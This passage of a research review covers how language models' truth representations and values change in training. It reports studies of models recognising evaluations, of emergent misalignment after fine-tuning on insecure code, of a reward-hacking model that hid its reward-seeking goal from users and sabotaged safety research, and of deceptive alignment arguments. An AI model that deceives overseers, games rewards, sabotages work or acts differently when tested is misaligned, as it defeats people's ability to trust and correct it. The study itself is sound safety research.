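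In the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the network on 512 subjects with $\rho = 0.99$ and repeated the run with five random seeds. The network memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in sequences that began with a false statement, and a linear probe could not yet tell true sequences from false ones. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, the probe's performance rose abruptly. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement.

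This is a phase shift, because the network gains a new feature and changes its predictions accordingly. In this report's terms, it had knowledge first and something like belief later. The delay grew as false sequences became rarer, but the encoding still appeared at $\rho = 0.999$. It didn't appear when there were no false sequences, apparently because the network learned to ignore the first pair. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the timing precisely.

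"Truth" in this task means agreement with the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training text, which is the network's only source of information about the world. If most of that text repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would mark the misconception as true and the correction as false. A truth probe might then identify the consensus in the training data very accurately but misclassify claims wherever that consensus is wrong.

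### Truth signals in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on English sentences about one kind of fact at a time, such as where people work. The models again memorised first and encoded truth later. But the researchers had paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment didn't test whether ordinary text contains enough of this pattern to produce the same result.

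The next experiment used Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta. When two false sentences preceded a statement about which language someone speaks, the model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability than when two true sentences did. Adding a truth direction to the activations tended to restore some of that probability, even with the false sentences still in the prompt. This result supports the use condition for this type of fact. The drop in probability fits the hypothesis, which holds that the truth signal serves partly to recognise unreliable speakers, but a model that merely imitates an unreliable speaker would show the same drop.

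Only the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B show how the signal forms in ordinary pretraining. Ravfogel and colleagues placed a factual statement after others that were all true or all false, and measured how well a probe could tell which. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

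| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Pythia also learns facts before it develops a truth signal, but the two stages overlap, and the probe improves gradually over most of the run. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that this is because new facts keep appearing in its training data, whereas the toy network could memorise all of its facts first. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up over many layers. The toy network therefore shows one way a truth signal can arise, but it probably arises differently in large models. The change in Pythia may well be qualitative, since the probe was no better than guessing at step 1,000, but nothing suggests that it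 was abrupt.

### Beliefs about the model's own situation

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is an AI model, and of whether someone is training, testing or using it. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and some arguments about deceptive AI take this ability as a premise. Most of the recent evidence is about models recognising tests. Studies from 2025 by Needham and colleagues, among others, observed this in models whose weights are public, and AI developers have reported it in their own models. In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model mentioned too often that it was being evaluated.

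*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked inside six models, with 7 to 49 billion weights, for signs that they recognise when they are being evaluated. The researchers wrote 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activations between the two as a direction, then tested whether it separated real user conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. At several other layers it fell below 0.5, which is chance level, especially in the Olmo 3 models.

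Olmo 3 is useful because its developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base models already separated tests from conversations to some extent. This separation improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed. The direction also rotated during fine-tuning, by about 44 degrees in the 7-billion-weight model and 34 degrees in the 32-billion-weight one. Through the later stages it rotated by less than 4 degrees.

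A base model should be able to tell these prompts apart, because exam questions and casual chats continue differently and recognising the difference lowers the loss during pretraining. The probe may partly be detecting style. Heidari and colleagues showed that a random direction doesn't separate the prompts in the same way, but the probe's direction could still represent formal or careful writing. More importantly, a model can recognise a test question without representing itself as the one taking the test. Base models continue text by any author, so it's unclear what "itself" would refer to.

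Models' comments about being tested provide a little more evidence. A second AI model read responses to 1,000 MASK questions and looked for signs that the model answering them knew it was being tested. It found at least weak signs in 0.5 per cent of responses from the smaller Olmo 3 base model and 3.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. For the larger model, the figure rose from 0.9 to 3.4 per cent over the same stage and reached 6.1 per cent after the final stage of reasoning training. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

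The internal signal barely predicted which prompts would produce such a response. Across all six models and all layers, the correlation stayed below 0.19, and in most of them it was no higher than for random directions. Yet when Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models along the direction, the average awareness score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about being tested, even though it doesn't normally determine it.

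On this evidence, models begin to recognize tests during pretraining, and post-training strengthens that recognition. This looks more like a change of degree than a phase shift. A qualitative change could still have happened if fine-tuning connected "this is a test" with "I am an AI model that someone is testing", but the experiment didn't measure the second idea separately. It also compared only one base checkpoint of each Olmo 3 model with the later stages, so it can't show when in pretraining the recognition first appeared.

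### The diamond in the vault

Truth probes would be most valuable when people can't check the answer themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described why these are also the hardest cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a plan. The owners choose a plan whose predicted video shows the diamond safely in place.

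Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor may well have to represent the theft and the picture. To try to extract that knowledge, the owners train a reporter on cases that people have labelled. The reporter reads the predictor's activations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

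| Situation | Correct answer | Answer of a person who watches the video |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond on its stand | Yes | Yes |
| Empty stand | No | No |
| Picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two situations. A reporter that translates what the predictor represents gets both right, and so does a reporter that works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two reporters disagree only in the third situation, which is the one the owners care about, so more labels of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish between them.

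The problem gets harder if the predictor has a different ontology from ours. It might represent the vault as an arrangement of atoms, or in terms nobody has named, so that no single part of its activity corresponds to "the diamond". Translating this into our terms would be complicated, so training might favour the simpler reporter, which imitates human judgement. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, but they could describe a failure case for every strategy they considered.

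A change of ontology during training could make a reliable probe unreliable, though so far this is only a thought experiment. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the predictor represents the diamond as an object in a place, and a probe reads this correctly even when a picture covers the camera. Later in training, the predictor switches to a finer description, and the direction the probe reads now tracks whether the video shows a diamond. The probe still gets the first two situations right, so the owners see no drop in accuracy. Fitting a new probe wouldn't solve the problem, because they still lack labels for the third situation.

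A much simpler version of the labelling problem occurs in existing models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concerns truth probes that researchers fit on cases where a model gives the answer its instructions prescribe. A probe can't distinguish "this is true" from "this is the prescribed answer" in such data. It can then fail on new cases, even though a linear probe fitted on better data could recover the truth from the same activations.

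### How far current truth probes generalise

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of existing probes. It uses true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted on any one type worked well on the others. This is good evidence for uniformity, since "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" have little in common except that both are true in the relevant sense.

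The probes failed on two kinds of lie. In one, a user claimed expertise and stated an answer, and the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. Probes fitted on the five types of statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted on the second kind of lie scored only 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. This resembles the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found on "opposite day".

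When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the types of statement and lie together, it did well on every type. A general truth direction therefore exists, but fitting on ordinary facts doesn't find it. They conclude that models have many truth directions, some general and some specific to one type of statement. Steering along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one made it slightly worse. This makes it hard to call the general direction a belief, because it meets the uniformity condition but seems to fail the use condition. The specific directions seem to meet the use condition but fail the uniformity condition.

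Post-training makes models represent lies told to please a user less like ordinary falsehoods. Probes fitted on ordinary statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues fitted new probes for each version, so a shift in the probe directions between versions can't explain the decline. The relation between the two kinds of falsehood changed, which is a change of geometry in the sense used above, although it may be only a matter of degree.

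They didn't test a probe from the base model on the finished model, which is how a developer would reuse an old probe. Even a new probe is reliable only for the kinds of falsehood in its training data. The probe that worked on every kind of lie in the test had been trained on examples of each, and a developer can't collect examples of a kind of lie that nobody has noticed yet.

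## Values: how a model's preferences could change in kind

A developer who could read all of a model's beliefs would still not know what the model would do. Two models could both represent that a shortcut would pass a program's tests without fixing the program, but only one might take the shortcut, because they favour different things. "Values" is the usual word for what a system favours, but researchers use it for three things that can change separately.

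### Representing values, having preferences, pursuing goals

A model *represents* human values if its activations encode what people care about. It would predict text poorly without this, since a trade union and an employers' federation would finish the same sentence about wages differently. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, along which a probe separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democratic members with an AUROC of 0.935. The model can have this direction without favoring either party.

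A model has *consistent preferences* if its choices don't contradict each other. If it picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, it should also pick tea over water. It *acts on a goal* if it adapts its behaviour to bring about some outcome, for example by finding a second route when the first is blocked. A model could rank hundreds of outcomes consistently without ever acting to bring one about.

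A phase shift would look different in a model's representation of values, its preferences and its goals. The model might replace separate features for cruelty, theft and lying with a single feature for wrongdoing, which new probes could detect. Its preferences would change in kind if choices that used to depend on unrelated features came to depend on one internal ranking. Altering that ranking would then change its answers about both taxes and pets. A change of goals would show in which outcome the model keeps working towards when circumstances change, and could happen without any change in its knowledge of human values.

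Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and concludes that post-training disconnected a partisan direction in the model's activations from its output without removing it. The base model completed a sentence about a conservative think tank in the think tank's own voice, and one about a civil liberties group using "we". The post-trained model described both organisations from the outside. Five features that responded to partisan talk about policy were sometimes active in the base model but exactly zero in the post-trained one on all 84 test prompts. Yet a probe could still read party from the post-trained model's activations, and in earlier experiments, amplifying the partisan direction made that model's text more partisan. The evidence comes from one small model, and the probe's scores for the base model are hard to interpret because the probe's training data came from the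 post-trained model.

### When the terms of a goal disappear

A goal is defined using concepts, so changing those concepts can undermine it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what an agent faces when it replaces the ontology in which its goal is defined. In the paper's example, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms as basic objects, and it's no longer obvious which states of the world satisfy the goal.

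De Blanc also works through a case small enough to calculate. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a matching $\phi$ between the two ontologies that lets each one simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the result of a move there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new ontology predicts directly. The predicted sensor readings should agree as well. The value of a new state $s$ is then the average value of the old states $s'$ that it matches:

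$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

The first three columns of this table come from the best matching found in ten runs of a search program. The last column applies the same matching to a different goal, standing in the third cell.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
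| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over to the five-cell corridor, which still has a right end. The other goal becomes ambiguous. In the four-cell corridor, its target is both third from the left and second from the right. In the five-cell corridor these are different cells, and the old goal doesn't specify which one the programmer meant. The agent would go to the fourth cell, but only because of how the matching works.

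De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which could avoid the problem because they stay the same whatever the agent believes. He argues that the programmer cares about the world, and that a reading is only a proxy the agent might manipulate. He calls his own method ad hoc. It covers only simple models with a fixed set of states, and would take too much computation for large ones.

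De Blanc's agent stores its goal separately from its picture of the world, whereas training adjusts everything in a language model together. If a model's concept of harm changes gradually, whatever depends on that concept may change with it, without a crisis. How a change of ontology would affect a language model's values therefore remains a theoretical question.

### Many values becoming one

Values could also reorganise while the concepts stay the same. Ngo (2023) defines *value systematization* as the process by which an agent comes to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, where a person who starts with many separate moral intuitions comes to care mainly about welfare and values honesty, for example, only when it promotes welfare.

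Ngo expects AI systems to acquire values close to what earned high reward in training. These might include obedience and honesty, but also curiosity or access to more tools. A system that valued curiosity, tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these values into the goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might arrive at the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. Systematisation could therefore be harmless or dangerous, and Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect.

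Ngo's shortest description of this process is "grokking values". In networks trained on modular addition, weight decay favoured one general algorithm over a table of memorised answers. A similar pressure might replace separate dispositions with one general value. Ngo also describes an opposing tendency to keep existing values, which he calls conservatism. One source of conservatism is gradient descent, because it changes a network slowly.

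The comparison with grokking has an important limit, because values have no equivalent to the rules of addition. Those rules determine the right answer for every pair of numbers the network hasn't seen, so researchers can check whether it has generalised correctly. Several simple values, however, could fit the same training behaviour and disagree everywhere else, so "generalising" doesn't single out one of them. Ngo himself also notes that a simple value may need complicated strategies to put into practice, so systematising values might not make the network as a whole any simpler.

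Commenters on the post asked why an agent would systematise its values. If it values three things for their own sake, a simpler value that covers all three is at best a convenient shortcut, and the agent should keep checking it against the originals. One commenter added that people systematise their values mostly when they do explicit moral philosophy, which has little in common with gradient descent. Another thought that an agent could settle a conflict between two rules by adding an exception, as expert chess players refine their rules of thumb. Ngo replied that separate values are often poorly defined and don't determine what to do when they conflict, so a mind that notices and corrects parts of its thinking that make no sense would have a reason to systematise.

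Ngo's reply offers a motive that a capable agent could have, but we can learn little from it about current models, and he calls the idea very speculative. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which a broad value such as acquiring resources narrows to acquiring money because money was the only resource in training. Researchers looking for either process would have to look for a change in what the model's choices depend on. For example, a model that had valued honesty for its own sake but came to value it only as a means to other goals would behave exactly as before until lying became useful.

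### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The main evidence on consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 chat models to choose between two at a time by replying "A" or "B". They generally repeated each prompt ten times and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about those likely to be most informative.

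They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard tool for turning noisy choices into a scale. It gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and predicts that a language model will choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take three outcomes with utilities of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, each with a variance of 0.32. The model should choose the first over the second about 84 per cent of the time, and the second over the third equally often. It should choose the first over the third about 98 per cent of the time. If it chose the third half the time instead, no set of utilities would fit all three comparisons well. How accurately the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fit therefore measures how coherent the preferences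 are.

This accuracy rose steadily with scale. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25 per cent that coin flips would produce. Linear probes also predicted an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and were more accurate in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues report no size at which coherence suddenly appears, so the evidence points to a gradual change. The evidence comes from finished models, so it can't show when in training coherence develops.

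It is less clear whether larger models have more coherent values or are just better at answering this kind of question. Several of the trends measure a model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A weak model that often picks the wrong answer letter will look incoherent whatever it prefers. A model that has learned what people generally want could rank outcomes consistently by predicting a typical person's choice.

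One of the paper's experiments makes this second explanation more plausible. Mazeika and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play different American politicians and fitted utilities to each one's answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So the same weights can produce very different rankings depending on who the model is playing, and the utilities fitted without such a prompt may belong to the assistant character that post-training created.

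### Whether the preferences survive a change of format

Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording, punctuation, option labels and language of their questions, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated. The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to choose "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow "neither", and they support this with their finding that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better.

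Changing the kind of task tests a model's preferences harder than changing the wording does. Tam notes that questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree have often found a left-wing lean, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave balanced answers when allowed to complete sentences freely. The lean may therefore come partly from the format. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out in a simulated environment. The same model showed very different priorities in the two formats.

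Mazeika and colleagues did find some connection with behaviour. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But the models were still only saying what they would choose. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, gave a more telling example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team asked Claude, which Anthropic develops, how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The question wasn't about Claude's preferences, but something like a preference seems to have influenced its factual answer.

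The models' stated preferences become more coherent with size, but coherent answers in one format are weak evidence of a goal that the model pursues in other formats. Showing a phase shift in goals would require evidence from what models do.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known sudden change in model behaviour involving values is emergent misalignment. A developer trains a well-behaved model a little further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and it begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions,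 and in 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the flawed code alone can't explain the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the fine-tuning on models from four families, with secure code as the control. A judge model scored the answers to the eight questions for alignment, from 0 to 100:

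| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code did much more damage in every case, although even harmless fine-tuning lowered the scores of the two Qwen models. The effect was less clear when Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on both original code datasets. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after the educational version, which if anything reverses the original result.

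The change can happen quickly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models by training only a very small set of added weights. The direction of these weights turned sharply during training. The researchers linked this to a change in behaviour and called both changes phase transitions. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) also reports a rapid transition, but the behaviour changed later than would be expected from the peak in the size of the training updates. Internal and visible changes can therefore happen at different times, even in a short fine-tuning run.

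Nadaf calculated which way the first training update would move the model's preference between misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code pushed harder towards the misaligned answers than the same code with an educational framing on 69 per cent of 75 groups of questions. The difference was only about 7 per cent of the push that both had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. Still, the effect of the first update predicted fairly well on which questions the preference would move most by step 375. A change that looks sudden in the model's answers may therefore have begun at the first step.

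### Misalignment from cheating on tasks

In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar effect when a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. They first gave the model information about ways to get a high reward on coding tasks without doing the work. As the model learned to use these methods during training, it became more broadly misaligned. Even so, this setting is closer to ordinary development, where a faulty check can reward cheating without anyone noticing.

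Evans describes two of the results in his interview with Qureshi. When users asked the model about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and then told them it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research.

The sabotage is better evidence of a changed goal than any questionnaire, because it required the model to do something harmful during a practical task. The private reasoning is harder to interpret, since a model that has learned to cheat for reward might well describe itself as a reward-seeker whether or not reward directs its behaviour elsewhere.

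### A change of values or a change of character

Fine-tuning may have changed what the model values, or it may have selected another character that the model could already play. The second explanation is the persona account. In its best-known version, which Costa and Vicente summarise, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many kinds of people, and post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. When the training data show this Assistant writing sabotaged code, a malicious or sarcastic character fits the data better than a helpful one.

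A hypothetical calculation shows why a narrow lesson could have broad effects. Suppose a model starts with three possible characters, and training changes each one's probability in proportion to how well it predicts the examples.

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing a flawed answer | After one flawed answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98% | 1% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
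| Harmful in general | 1.99% | 50% | 50.3% | 97.6% |
| Harmful only in code | 0.01% | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |

A character who is harmful in general and one who is harmful only when writing Python predict the flawed code equally well, so the code isn't evidence for one over the other. The generally harmful character remains more probable because it was more probable to begin with, as such characters are far more common in written text. The change is also abrupt, although each example adds the same amount of evidence.

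Good examples on other subjects should then favour the narrow character. If the generally harmful character gives a good answer half the time and the narrow one 99 per cent of the time, eight good answers are enough for the narrow one to overtake it. Evans reports a similar result. When his team mixed harmful examples on a single topic into a larger set of harmless ones, the model behaved normally until a prompt touched on that topic, and then gave harmful advice even on unrelated questions. A safety test that never mentioned the topic would have missed this.

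Another of the team's experiments supports the persona account more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, which together fit Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views. The researchers had kept politics out of the data, so those views must have come from what the model had learned about him before fine-tuning.

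However, gradient descent isn't the same as weighing characters by probability. Evans says nobody has a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours. The persona account has to explain why they don't learn such behaviours here.

### Looking for the character before fine-tuning

If the account is right, researchers should be able to find the harmful character in the model before fine-tuning and control it. One tool is the persona vector, a direction for a trait such as flattery or malice. Researchers compute it in much the same way as the direction that separated favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and steer the model along it to strengthen or weaken the trait. Evans cautions that a persona vector lets researchers influence behaviour but doesn't explain everything the model represents about an idea such as evil.

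*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in well-behaved models and reduced it almost to normal in misaligned ones. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

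Nadaf ran the most direct test, on an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations depended on the model's representation of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf reduced the differences to four directions. The directions from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

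He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

These interventions show that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character rather than a specific route to misalignment. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. The rest may depend on something that fine-tuning added, or the later removal may be a weaker intervention.

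Steering with persona vectors can also increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-weight model away from the harmful direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering, but they ran only one seed per condition.

### Evidence against a simple switch

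Other results from 2026 don't fit the idea of a model swapping one intact character for another. Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5, repeating each question ten times. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code. After the insecure code, its answers also varied more when it repeated a question in the same role. It still scored about as well on a general knowledge test and followed a simple instruction perfectly, so the damage seemed to be specific to playing characters.

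In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 different roles also varied along fewer effective dimensions after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, and think it happens alongside the shift to a darker character. It is the best evidence that harmful fine-tuning changes how a model represents characters, not only which one it plays. But it comes from one training run per condition, and a reduction in dimensions could be a change of degree rather than of kind. Much of the instability also appeared after harmless fine-tuning. The measure of stability fell by 75 per cent on average after insecure code and by 60 per cent after secure code.

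In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on six kinds of bad behaviour. Some of the resulting models acted harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others acted just as harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. A single stored villain persona can't explain both patterns. Defenders of the persona account could reply that written text also contains many characters who do harm and claim to be good, but if they can find a character to fit every result, their account is hard to refute.

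The persona account still explains the most, particularly the views the model picked up from 90 harmless facts. If it is broadly right, emergent misalignment is a rapid change in behaviour, and possibly in goals, that mostly draws on representations the model already had. It would then be a poor example of a model forming new values, but just as dangerous, because a small amount of training can bring out the harmful character. The reward-exploitation results fit this account least well. Evans thinks most sophisticated behaviour in current models works through characters, but suspects that some drive towards reward may not be fully part of the assistant character.

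Nadaf's injection experiment suggests a way to separate the two explanations. If adding existing directions to the original model can reproduce everything the fine-tuned model does, fine-tuning has created no new values. So far he has matched the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers, but not their content or its behavior in long tasks. He also extracted the directions from a model that had already gone through post-training, so his experiment can't show whether they came from pretraining alone.

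## Whether unsupervised training gives an early head start

Nadaf's experiments leave open how much of a model's character comes from pretraining. Some researchers think that pretraining does much of the work, and that this is good news. By the time developers begin training a model to act, it has learned from a vast amount of human writing and probably has a concept of what they want. Their argument has four steps:

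1. Pretraining teaches a model human concepts, including the base goal, which is the goal that the developers want to instil.
2. It does so before the model has any long-term goals.
3. Later training then only has to connect the model's behaviour to a concept it already has.
4. A misaligned goal therefore has no time to form first.

The argument matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can later pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) explains the idea with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large company and has to choose someone to run it. A candidate who wants the company for himself will behave just like one who wants to help, at least until he gets the job.

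### Alignment by default

A model can predict people well without containing their values in a usable form. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, and it would contain their values somewhere, as their brains do. But nobody could pick out those values and tell another system to pursue them. For that, a model needs what Wentworth calls a simple embedding, such as a single neuron or direction that stands for the concept.

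Neural networks form simple embeddings of many things, such as trees, without being explicitly trained to. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of everything about an object that matters far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no difference to someone across a field. A network with limited capacity can keep the summary and drop the rest, so very different networks should learn similar concepts. Human values are a harder case because they are a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of a tree. Wentworth still gave a 70 per cent chance that systems trained for prediction would form a simple embedding of human values.

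He was much less confident about what comes next. Any data on what people want are only a proxy. Ratings, for example, record what the raters approved of. A system trained on ratings could learn to predict the raters, including their mistakes, or it could use the concept of human values it already has, which may fit the ratings almost as well. Wentworth hoped for the second result, but it requires data good enough to single out human values and too noisy to reveal how the ratings came about, and he warned that such data may not exist. Even if the simple embedding exists, he gave this path a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned system.

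Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14 per cent. Wentworth's overall figure is about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thinks the right concept will probably be there, so most of his doubt is about whether training will connect the system to it.

### Wheaton's ordering argument

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, is far more optimistic. He considers a model that developers pretrain on text and then train with human feedback to follow directions within ethical limits. To become deceptively aligned, it would need four properties:

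- *Goal-directed behaviour.* The model has goals about the outside world.
- *Long-term goals.* It cares about what happens after the current training episode.
- *A concept of the base goal.* Without one, it couldn't play along.
- *Situational awareness.* It knows that it is in training and that its actions affect how training changes it.

Wheaton argues that the outcome depends on the order in which these develop. If the model understands the base goal first and then begins to pursue another goal, pursuing that other goal will earn less reward on some training examples. Wheaton calls these differential adversarial examples. On each one, gradient descent pushes the model towards the base goal, which the model already represents. He points out that the usual story about deception assumes such examples exist, because a model that never earned less reward by pursuing its own goal would have no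 reason to pretend.

It is dangerous if the model already has its own long-term goal and situational awareness when it works out what the developers want. It can then start pretending to share their aim right away. From then on, it gets the training examples right, so training no longer corrects its goal.

The model's concept of the base goal doesn't have to be accurate. A model that misunderstands an ethical rule, but tries to follow the rule as it understands it, has no separate goal to protect. An example that exposes the mistake will improve both its concept and its goal. If a model instead wants to make paperclips, training can improve its concept of the base goal without changing what it wants.

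Wheaton expects long-term goals to develop late. In pretraining, the model's prediction of one token has no effect on how the next is scored, so making one prediction worse can't improve the score on another. In fine-tuning, each update improves performance on the current batch of examples, and developers will probably start with short tasks because they are easier. He concludes that deceptive alignment has a less than 1 per cent chance of emerging by default in transformative AI. He assumes plenty of pretraining data, so the estimate may not apply to robots, and he excludes models that try to maximise reward for its own sake.

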